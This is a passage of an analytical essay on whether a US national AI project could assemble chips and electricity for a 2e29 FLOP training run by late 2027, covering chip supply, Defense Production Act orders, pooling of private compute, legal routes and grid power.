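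The same delay limits what a government could change at existing fabs. A chip that ships on September 1, 2027 starts as a wafer around mid-May, so a project approved in January would have four and a half months to influence what TSMC makes for it.

### What priority orders could do

The government could also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it require companies to fill its orders first. Berg and Ho discuss the Act mainly as a way to build power plants faster. They note that the government invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic and that the Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating, AAA.

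The Act doesn't give the US government authority over a fab in Taiwan or a memory plant in South Korea. However, four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that they used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025. Priority orders to these companies could redirect most of the world's new AI chips without any change at the factories. These orders would also work faster than new wafer orders, because they could cover finished or nearly finished chips.

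On the projection above, the industry will ship about 41 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2027. If the project took half of them, a 100-day run could reach 1.4e29 FLOP, slightly more than Berg and Ho's budget calculation gives. Reaching 2e29 FLOP would take about 70% of them.

Half of those chips would cost the project around $420 billion at unchanged prices, well above an Apollo-sized budget. The cloud companies would also lose much of the capacity they had planned for their customers. They have made large commitments on the assumption that this capacity will arrive. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, though these also cover energy and other items. A government willing to take this capacity from the cloud companies would have nearly as strong a reason to take over chips already installed.

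Money lets the project compete for chips, though its own buying raises the price. Priority orders could give it a large share of new chips within months by diverting them from other buyers. Neither money nor priority orders could add much fab or memory capacity before the end of 2027.

### Could a determined government speed things up?

A government could most plausibly increase supply by guaranteeing demand. Chip manufacturers are wary of building too much because an idle fab is very expensive. SK hynix, for example, plans to build the shells of new plants early but equip them in stages as demand develops. A government that promised to buy the output for ten years would remove much of that risk, and manufacturers might then order equipment sooner.

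Private buyers are already offering similar guarantees, though. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 customers, backed by deposits. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for its production lines and for ASML's machines. SK hynix isn't short of cash either, since it plans to return about 100 trillion won, or $75 billion, to shareholders for 2026. That is more than the $60–64 billion TSMC plans to invest that year, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 and blames it on difficult technology and the time it takes to build plants. A government guarantee wouldn't help much with either, but it could still raise output in 2029 or 2030.

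Faster permits would help with building in the United States. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and Edelman and Ho accept that a national project with enough political will could shorten lead times. Their best example is the first Colossus data center, which xAI completed in 122 days rather than the more typical one to two years. This is good evidence that a government could build data centers quickly, but because xAI was installing chips that Nvidia could already supply, it is weak evidence that anyone could manufacture chips quickly.

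In a war or comparable emergency, a government could ration the chips and memory that go into consumer products. Most advanced wafers in 2025 went into phones, PCs and other non-AI products, so there was plenty of capacity to reassign to AI chips. Memory would still limit the number of AI chips, but a project could accept chips with less memory, as some private customers are doing. This is the best argument that total AI compute could rise above trend by late 2027. But rationing would need the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea, and the decision would have to come early in 2027 because of the 16-week delay.

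Government money would matter more if private money ran short. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they took in. The four largest spenders lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their results, as investors worried about returns on AI. If the companies had to cancel orders in 2027, a government could buy those chips for its project without taking them from other buyers, and for much less than they cost in late 2026. Its purchases would also keep chip output from falling.

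### A crisis over Taiwan

A national project on this scale would need an extraordinary political motive. A conflict with China over Taiwan is one of the most likely, but it is also the event most likely to cut off the chip supply. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war would make it harder for Nvidia to deliver chips, though they add that it could strengthen the incentive to push the project forward.

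If TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped shipping in January 2027, the world would have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, plus whatever other factories could add, compared with about 100 million on the current trend. Memory from South Korea would be of little use without processors. TSMC's expansion abroad won't end the dependence on Taiwan soon. The company plans 13 more plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six elsewhere (张 2026, *台积电法说会*).

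The number of chips the government could buy would therefore depend heavily on the timing of the crisis. If tension rose for a year without fighting, the government would have a reason to stockpile chips and could use priority orders to do so while the supply chain still worked. If a blockade came without warning, no budget could replace the missing chips by the end of 2027, and the project would have to train almost entirely on chips already in the country.

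## What pooling the chips a country already has would add

A government pools AI chips by persuading or forcing the companies that control them to let one developer use them. This makes a training run larger without adding any chips to the country's total. The gain depends on how widely the chips are spread among companies beforehand. If one developer already used nearly all of them, pooling would add almost nothing.

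Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the compute available to the largest project by 4 to 5, which they think would bring scaling forward by about a year. They give this figure in a note without showing how they derived it. It depends on the merged project devoting the same share of its chips to its largest run as a private developer does.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

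In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Companies need time to install chips after delivery, so fewer were in operation by then, about 16 million if installation takes three months or 12 million if it takes six. Only working chips can train a model, so 16 million is a better starting point for a pooled run than 20 million.

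A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their share is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. A government could therefore reach most of the chips by dealing with five companies.

These companies use only some of their chips to develop frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three main uses: renting chips to cloud customers, supplying the companies' own AI labs, and running products such as search and the systems that choose ads and posts. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside analysts estimated that Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommendations in mid-2025, though Meta has since shifted toward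 frontier AI.

Together, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five labs with the most compute, which also include Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for each lab:

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
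|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's total, so merging the leading labs would fall a little short of Berg and Ho's figure of 4 to 5 times. To get more, the project would also have to take chips from cloud customers, advertising systems and smaller developers.

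### Chips in the United States and chips owned by Americans

The American share of AI compute is similar whether measured by ownership or by location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, own 71% of the world's AI compute, wherever their data centers are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

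A government has more direct power over data centers in its own country than over those its companies own abroad. The US government can physically control a data center in Texas, whoever owns it. For an American company's data center in Europe or the Gulf, it would have to give orders to the company, and the host country could object. If 72% of the world's compute is in the US and the five companies own 71%, at least 43% must be both in the US and owned by one of the five. The true overlap is probably much larger.

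American companies together own more than 71%, because that figure leaves out xAI and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Dean's forecast puts the US-owned share at about 87%. The share must be below 95%, since Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The calculations below use the 72% located in the United States, because a government could most reliably obtain those chips.

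### Testing the claim of 4 to 5 times

If 72% of the 16 million working chips were in the United States, the country had about 11.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 6.6 times as many as OpenAI used. Assuming the slower installation time, it had 5.0 times as many. Berg and Ho's estimate is therefore somewhat low for that date, at least if the project takes every chip in the country.

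It was probably further off when they wrote. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, when the world's stock was about a third of what it would be a year later. Pooling the US share at that point would have given a project roughly ten times OpenAI's compute.

The multiple is falling because OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world's stock has been tripling. OpenAI has forecast internally that its data centers will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example. OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt has been growing by about a third each year, and if that continues, 12 GW would support about 20 million H100-equivalents. At the growth rate used below, the United States would have about 79 million at the end of 2027, so pooling them would give a project about four times OpenAI's compute. Berg and Ho's figure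 therefore looks about right for 2027, the year that matters most to their estimate.

But a multiple of four or five is far too small to produce a run of 2e29 FLOP on its own. Most of the increase comes from using all the chips for one run, which a developer could do without merging with anyone. With Berg and Ho's settings of FP8 and 40% utilization, the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could perform 1.2e28 FLOP in 100 days, 24 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Adding every other working chip in the country would multiply that by 6.6, to about 8e28 FLOP. If a merged project kept using its chips the way private labs do, its largest run would be only 6.6 times bigger than a private one.

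### The pooled run in 2027

The stock of chips has grown much faster than Berg and Ho expected. At the end of 2025, 16 million H100-equivalents were working worldwide, about 11 million of them added that year. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate used above, the world total would be about 43 million at the end of 2026 and 109 million a year later. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

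In late September 2027, when a 100-day run would have to start, about 87 million would be working. The US share would be 62 million, more than twice the 27 million in Berg and Ho's projection, which counted only Nvidia's chips. With their settings, the largest possible run is:

62 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64e6 s ≈ 4.3e29 FLOP

That is about 20,000 times GPT-4's training compute and twice Berg and Ho's headline estimate. This table shows how the result changes with how many chips were working at the end of 2025 and the growth in chip additions since then.

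| Case | Working at end of 2025 | Yearly growth of additions | US chips, late September 2027 | 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 million | 2.0 times | 36 million | 2.5e29 |
| Central | 16 million | 2.5 times | 62 million | 4.3e29 |
| High | 20 million | 2.7 times | 86 million | 5.9e29 |

These totals are a new calculation from Epoch AI's estimates, which don't include a pooled run. The low case assumes that installation takes six months and that growth slows. The high case assumes that companies install chips as soon as they buy them and that additions keep growing at their 2025 rate. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* put growth in total capacity at 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would give an even larger stock, but that average includes the 2023 surge.

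The range leaves out some uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it doesn't deduct retired chips. The US share could also fall if companies build more of their new data centers abroad. None of this would lower the central estimate enough for the chip supply alone to rule out 2e29 FLOP. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats 62 million chips of different makes, in many places, as one machine.

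### What the project would take away from everyone else

Almost all of these chips would otherwise be doing paid work or research. Companies were already short of compute in 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute and had set daily limits for some subscribers, and that Anthropic was metering use during weekday peak hours. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record investment. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year.

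The cost of diverting chips depends greatly on how many the government takes. In the table below, the government takes a quarter, half or all of the 62 million H100-equivalents in the country in late September 2027 and pays their owners rent for 100 days.

| Share taken | Chips taken | Run (FLOP) | Chips left for everyone else | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 million | 1.1e29 | 47 million, about as many as in June 2027 | $40–65 billion |
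| 50% | 31 million | 2.2e29 | 31 million, about as many as at the end of 2026 | $75–130 billion |
| 100% | 62 million | 4.3e29 | none | $150–255 billion |

The upper rents assume about $15,000 per H100-equivalent per year, based on 2025, when OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute and used about 1 million H100-equivalents on average. The lower rents assume that this price falls as the amount of compute a dollar buys grows by roughly 30% a year. A shortage could push rents well above this range. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for the 300,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium.

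Taking half the chips would be enough for Berg and Ho's 2e29 FLOP. Because the stock is growing so fast, this would leave the rest of the economy with the capacity it had about nine months earlier, which looks more bearable than losing "half the country's AI compute" suggests. But by September 2027 customers would have built their work around the newer capacity, and demand has been growing faster than supply.

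Counting H100-equivalents also understates the loss, because serving customers depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which the count leaves out. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic, so newer chips are better at serving than their arithmetic speed implies. A project that trained on the newest chips would therefore take a larger share of the country's serving capacity than of its H100-equivalents.

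The government could reduce the disruption by taking research compute first. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and the other half to serve customers. If the other four leading labs did the same, their combined research compute was about 3 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the working chips in the United States. A project that took a quarter of the country's chips could therefore, in principle, leave paid services running. But it would have to stop nearly all other frontier research for more than three months, including the experiments developers use to decide how to design a large run.

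Companies could also serve more people with less compute by moving them to smaller models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will push everyday users toward cheaper models, and argues that they might not lose capability because small models are improving quickly. This would save compute on ordinary chatbot use, but much less on businesses that pay for the strongest models to write software, and those payments finance much of the industry's growth.

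If the government announces a pooling plan in advance, it may have fewer chips to pool. The 62 million chips will exist in September 2027 only if companies keep buying them because they expect to profit from them. A company that expects the state to take its chips has reason to order fewer or install them abroad. Paying generous rent would weaken this incentive, but companies would still risk losing customers to foreign competitors.

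### Contracts, orders and nationalization

The government's simplest option is to rent the chips. Companies already rent chips from their rivals on a large scale, as in Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1, and a cloud company can reassign chips to a new customer without moving them. A government paying the market rate could probably get some capacity quickly. It couldn't get half the country's chips this way, because the cloud companies have promised most of their capacity to other customers and would have to break those contracts.

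The Defense Production Act could help with that. Besides giving the government priority for goods, the Act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense, and cloud computing is a service. It protects companies from liability when obeying an order makes them break a contract. It also gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they cooperate under a government-approved agreement, which would be useful for a project that joins competitors.

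Still, the Act is weaker than Berg and Ho suggest. They write that the government can use it to requisition resources and the means of generating energy, but Congress let its original requisition powers lapse decades ago. The remaining powers let the government require companies to fill its orders first and direct how they allocate what they produce. An order for most of the country's data center capacity would go far beyond the Act's usual uses, and the companies would have strong reasons to challenge it in court. Congress also has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically.

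Nationalization would give the government the most control, but it would almost certainly need a new law. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Buying all 62 million H100-equivalents would cost nearly $1.3 trillion before any discount for age, assuming about $20,000 each, the average implied by the private spending projected for 2027. That is at least five times the cost of renting them for 100 days.

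Congress could instead authorize temporary control of the chips without taking ownership. The federal government ran the railroads this way from December 1917 to March 1920 and compensated their owners. This is a closer match for a training run than the steel seizure, because a project needs the chips for only a few months. But unlike the railroads, which kept carrying freight under government control, pooled AI chips would stop doing their previous work.

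### Would one merged project move faster?

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the government to take this step for reasons of national security. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that officials will start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needs an "AGI Manhattan Project", perhaps after discovering that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. He treats AI as a decisive military technology, which would make it hard for a government to leave its development to private companies.

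*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this and compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the Internet. One reader replied that those industries had no bottleneck that a government could easily watch and control, as uranium enrichment was for nuclear weapons. The reader found the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fairly convincing. The ownership data show that five companies hold most of the chips, which supports the reader's view that government control is feasible. The data don't show that a government would want to take the chips, or that the merged project would do better research.

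Competing labs keep their methods secret, so they repeat one another's experiments and mistakes. Most of their research compute goes to experiments. A merged project could run each experiment once, share the result, and use the freed compute to test new ideas or do a larger final run. It could also give the best researchers from every lab access to the largest fleet of chips. These gains come from sharing knowledge as well as chips, so a government that took only the chips would miss much of the benefit.

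A merger could destroy some advantages of competition, though. Five labs can back five different approaches, and a lab that thinks its rival is wrong can prove it. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but newer techniques, which shows how much a change of method can matter. A single project under pressure to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending might stick with a familiar method for too long. Some researchers would also refuse to work for it, especially if it was secret or military.

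A merger takes time even when everyone cooperates. The labs use different chips, software and training data, and the new project would have to choose among them before it could plan a joint training run. Google merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and announced the first Gemini models eight months later, so a merger of large research groups doesn't have to stop progress. But those labs already had the same owner and used the same company's chips. Joining OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would be much harder, and a delay of eight months would use up most of the time between January and September 2027.

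Berg and Ho also note that developers usually prepare for a large run with smaller ones that reveal problems early. They think this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than OpenAI expected. A project that spent most of 2027 merging would have little time for these tests before starting a run hundreds of times larger than any known one. The merger is therefore more likely to slow the project than speed it up if the deadline is December 2027. With several more years, the savings from shared research could outweigh the delay.

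Companies may also do some of the pooling without a government. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20% and grow a third faster than the industry each year, they will use about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a simple illustration, but it shows why a national project's advantage could shrink the longer a government waits.

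### How close the Genesis Mission comes

The Genesis Mission is presented politically as a national project, but it has very little of the compute that such a project would have. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to build a shared platform for scientific AI from the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, with help from private companies. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

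The mission meets the first part of Berg and Ho's definition, because the government started it. It doesn't consolidate private compute, since the companies agreed to collaborate but kept control of their own chips. An executive order can't appropriate money, so the mission's budget depends on Congress, and the order doesn't commit the country to spending 0.4% or 0.8% of GDP.

The largest machine the department had announced by the end of 2025 was Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or one-seventh of what OpenAI was using at the time. Solstice could perform about 1.7e27 FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the compute used to train Grok 4. The pooled run in the central case for 2027 would be about 250 times larger than that 100-day run.

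## Whether there would be enough electricity, and in the right places

A training run on 27 million H100-equivalents would need roughly 18 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) of electrical capacity, two and a half times what Berg and Ho estimate. No site under construction comes close to that, so the single data center they had in mind almost certainly couldn't get enough electricity by 2027. A run of 2e29 FLOP could still have enough if it used chips where companies have already installed them, because those chips already have power.

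### Where the figure of 7.4 GW comes from

Berg and Ho assume that the project puts all its chips in one place. They chose this case because it is the hardest to supply. A run spread over many sites can draw on many parts of the grid. They start with an eight-chip H100 server that needs 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Nvidia rates the H100 itself at 700 watts, and the rest goes to memory, other processors, networking and fans.

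Berg and Ho add 10% for cooling and other overheads, which gives 38 GW for 27 million H100s. But many of the chips would be newer ones that do more arithmetic per watt. They assume that efficiency improves by 40% a year, which roughly halves the requirement to 18.5 GW. They then multiply by their utilization of 40%:

27 million × 1,275 W × 1.1 × 0.49 × 0.4 ≈ 7.4 GW

The efficiency factor of 0.49 isn't in their post. It is the value that makes their other inputs produce 7.4 GW.

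Multiplying by 0.4 is a mistake. A chip working at 40% of its peak arithmetic speed uses much more than 40% of its rated power, because it also needs electricity to move data and to keep its memory and circuits running while it waits for other chips.

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. While the server trained a language model with 13 billion parameters, it drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts, or 78% of its rating. A stress test that loaded every component as heavily as possible reached only 8.48 kilowatts. Berg and Ho's method implies 4.08 kilowatts for this server, which is less than the 4.68 kilowatts it drew during a light image-recognition job.

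The chips were busy 93% of the time while training the language model, but a chip counts as busy whenever it is doing anything at all, so the test doesn't show the power draw at exactly 40% of peak arithmetic speed. Still, the server was probably working in the usual range for large training runs.

A single server also avoids the delays that occur when thousands of servers exchange data. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined the Brookhaven measurements with data from training across several servers. Even the most intensive training averaged no more than 76% of the rated power.

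At 76% of the manufacturer's rating, the run would draw about 14 GW on average. The site would need more capacity than that to cover peaks, and Latif and colleagues note that designers usually plan for the full rating, which here is 18.5 GW. A government in a hurry could accept a smaller margin. The highest reading in the stress test was 83% of the rating, so about 15 GW might be enough.

### Checking the correction against real data centers

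Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate the computing power and electrical capacity of the largest AI data centers. It reports IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Dividing IT power by the number of H100-equivalents gives the power per H100-equivalent, which can be compared with Berg and Ho's figure.

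| Data center | Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | June 2026 | 0.28 million | 340 MW | 1,230 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | November 2026 | 1.02 million | 824 MW | 810 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | November 2026 | 1.48 million | 1,246 MW | 840 |
| Colossus 2 (forecast) | February 2027 | 1.82 million | 1,531 MW | 840 |
| Goodnight, Texas (forecast) | October 2027 | 2.01 million | 1,006 MW | 500 |
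| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa (forecast) | November 2027 | 2.25 million | 1,133 MW | 500 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana (forecast) | January 2028 | 4.14 million | 1,632 MW | 390 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin (forecast) | May 2028 | 4.53 million | 2,263 MW | 500 |

Berg and Ho's 7.4 GW comes to 250 watts per H100-equivalent without overheads. That is far below even the figure for Hyperion in 2028, which Epoch AI expects to be filled with the most efficient chips. The corrected figure is 620 watts, between the figures for sites operating in 2026 and those due in late 2027. This is plausible because a national stock at the end of 2027 would combine chips from both periods.

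This is consistent with Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips in January 2026. Epoch estimated that more than 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 GW of power, or about 670 watts each.

These comparisons aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI estimates most sites' computing power from their electrical capacity and the efficiency of the chips it expects them to hold. Colossus 2 is the best check, since its owner disclosed both the number of chips and the electrical capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes a company filing that gives about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts (MW) for the first part of the site. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per GB200, that is about 755 watts per H100-equivalent.

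If anything, 18.5 GW is a little low. The 99 sites Epoch AI covers have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW in total, so overheads add 30% to their IT power, rather than the 10% Berg and Ho assume. At 30%, the same 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 GW.

### Whether one site could get that much power

If the project needed 7.4 GW, Berg and Ho's case that it could power a single site would be reasonable. Companies planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027 that they hadn't planned in 2021, and much of it was already meant for data centers. But the corrected requirement is more than twice that 8.8 GW.

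Their alternative was to expand a large site already under way, either in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and to requisition electricity from nearby plants. They assumed planned capacity of 3.4 GW at Abilene and 4.5 GW at Homer City. The three plants they name near Abilene could add 5.8 GW, and the two near Homer City 3.7 GW. Each site would then have more than 7.4 GW, but only about half of 18.5 GW.

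To supply the rest, the government would have to take power from across the state. Berg and Ho put the extra electricity at about 2% of generating capacity in Texas and 6% in Pennsylvania. With the correction, the shares are about 10% and 29%. Berg and Ho argue that neighboring regions could replace what the project took, but the main Texas grid can import only about 1 GW. The plants near Abilene are 128 to 251 miles away by road, so the project would need power lines that could carry their output to the site.

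Plans for Abilene have shrunk since Berg and Ho wrote. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took an adjacent 900 MW site.

Paying for the power plants wouldn't be the main difficulty. Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 GW of gas-fired capacity would cost about $8 billion, so 18.5 GW would cost $20 billion at the same rate. Even if prices tripled, the plants would take less than a tenth of Berg and Ho's three-year budget of $732 billion.

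Construction time is a much bigger problem. Berg and Ho cite Epoch AI's earlier finding that power plants larger than 3 GW usually take about five years to build, and they point to Egypt as evidence that a government can go faster. Siemens and its partners built three 4.8 GW gas plants there in a little over two years. A project that started in January 2027 and matched that exceptional speed would finish in spring 2029. The Egyptian plants were also at three separate locations, and each would have supplied only about a quarter of the power this run needs.

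### The largest sites up to early 2028

Colossus 2 had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026, more than any other known data center. It should keep that lead until October 2027, when a Texas site that Google probably owns should reach about 2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Goodnight*. A 100-day training run at either site could reach about 1.3e28 FLOP by the end of 2027 or soon after. That is about 25 times Grok 4's training compute and one-fifteenth of Berg and Ho's headline estimate.

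In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the next step up to be about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at Cedar Rapids by November 2027. Its *QTS Cedar Rapids* now gives 2.25 million. Epoch AI cut the forecast on October 30, when it replaced many of the new Rubin chips with older B300s, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The site may therefore have the planned electricity but less computing power.

Berg and Ho's 27 million H100-equivalents would fill 12 sites the size of Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this trend continues to the end of 2027, the largest site would have about 7.5 million H100-equivalents at the top of the 90% interval. Epoch AI also reviewed the known projects and concluded that the largest site's computing power is unlikely to grow faster than this through 2028.

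Electrical capacity is growing more slowly than computing power because chips are becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site's IT power doubles every 10 months. At that rate, starting from Colossus 2's level in November 2026, the record would reach 17 GW, the IT power that 27 million H100-equivalents need, in about January 2030. Epoch AI separately forecasts that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW.

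Forecasts for single sites can be wrong by several months. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast 3.3 GW at the Wisconsin site by late 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 737 MW of IT power there from February 2027, with the remaining buildings due in May 2028. Colossus 2 grew faster than forecast, from 946 MW in August 2026 to 1,246 MW in November, which was already much of the increase that Epoch AI had expected by February. Neither error is large enough to produce an 18 GW site in 2027.

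### What holds a site back

Before a large data center can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to check that its lines and power plants can handle the extra demand. If they can't, the utility has to build new lines or substations before it can supply the site. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says these connections are the bottleneck that has pushed AI companies toward generating their own electricity, usually from natural gas.

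Developers of many of the largest sites now plan to generate power on site. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, found that the developer Crusoe applied in January 2026 to build a 933 MW gas plant at Goodnight. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) describes proposals for campuses of several gigawatts that would operate entirely off the grid. Uptime Intelligence has counted more than 350 announced projects of over 100 MW since early 2021, but going from an announcement to a working power plant takes much more work.

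Companies that avoid the wait for a grid connection still have to wait for equipment. A handful of manufacturers make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 their order books were full for years ahead. Large transformers, which change the voltage to a level a site can use, also take years to arrive. xAI got around the turbine shortage by using many small, mobile turbines. This works well for a few hundred megawatts, but 18 GW would require hundreds or thousands of them.

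Permits and local opposition can cause further delay. Gas turbines need air-pollution permits. According to Epoch AI, xAI placed turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby Memphis neighborhoods after xAI installed turbines for Colossus 1.

Rising electricity prices give residents another reason to object. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers, though some industry observers blamed the grid operator's poor demand forecasts. Data center approvals were also paused in 2026 in Texas, where Epoch AI covers more large AI sites than in any other state. Such a pause would be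 especially damaging to a new national campus, which would need all its approvals from scratch.

A site's electricity supply can be ready before its data center. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, new substations should be able to supply 1.8 GW to the Louisiana site from December 2026, but the first phase of the data center won't open until about January 2028. That would be about three years after Meta began clearing the land, in December 2024.

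### What the federal government could shorten

Priority orders under the Defense Production Act could also cover turbines and transformers, at least from companies in the United States. As with chips, the orders would mostly redirect existing output. A utility waiting for a turbine might lose its place to the project, and its customers would have less electricity in later years.

The government has more direct authority over the grid in an emergency. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and utilities to deliver electricity or make temporary connections. The Department of Energy has used it since 2025 to keep old coal plants open past their planned closing dates. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after 90 days, slightly less than the training run would take, but the department can renew it. Congress wrote this authority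 for electricity shortages, so a court might object if the department used it to create a shortage for other customers.

The government also owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, an electricity supplier with more than 30 GW of generating capacity. It powered the Manhattan Project's plants at Oak Ridge and now supplies the utility in Memphis. It could probably provide a few gigawatts for a national project without any requisition, but providing 18 GW would leave it unable to serve many of its 10 million customers.

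The best chance of getting a lot of electricity quickly is to use power plants that stand idle outside peak hours. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers partly shut down when demand is highest, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. The timing of Berg and Ho's run would help, because it would start in late September, after the summer peak in most of the country. But grid operators schedule much of their plant maintenance for autumn, so not all the spare capacity would be available.

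This estimate suggests that the country as a whole could supply 18 GW for a few months. But the spare capacity is spread across the national grid, and bringing the power to one place would require new transmission lines, which usually take many years to build. States approve most of these lines, so the federal government would probably need a new law to build them quickly.

### Chips that stay where they are

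If a project takes over chips without moving them, it needs no new power plants for them, because each working data center already has enough electricity for its chips, as well as cooling and a grid connection. Switching the chips from answering customers' questions to training a model may raise average electricity consumption, since data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. But consumption would stay within limits that the site's owner and utility have already agreed.

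The same applies to new chips that the government diverts from private buyers. If Microsoft has ordered chips for a building in Wisconsin, the project could take over the order and install the chips there. It would need a new source of electricity only if it put them somewhere else.

Training makes steadier demands on some parts of the grid and less steady demands on others. Newkirk and colleagues found that language models' power use swings in characteristic ways that could affect grid stability. In a joint run, power use at many sites could swing at once, for example when they all paused to exchange results. Operators can smooth these swings with batteries, which Colossus 2 already has, but a project would need to test this before connecting dozens of sites.

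Electricity could still limit how many chips are working by the time the run starts. In the central projection above, the United States has about 31 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 62 million in late September 2027. At 500 watts each, plus 30% for overheads, the additional 31 million would need about 20 GW. That is as much capacity as all 99 sites in Epoch AI's data had in November 2026, and companies would have to bring it into use in nine months.

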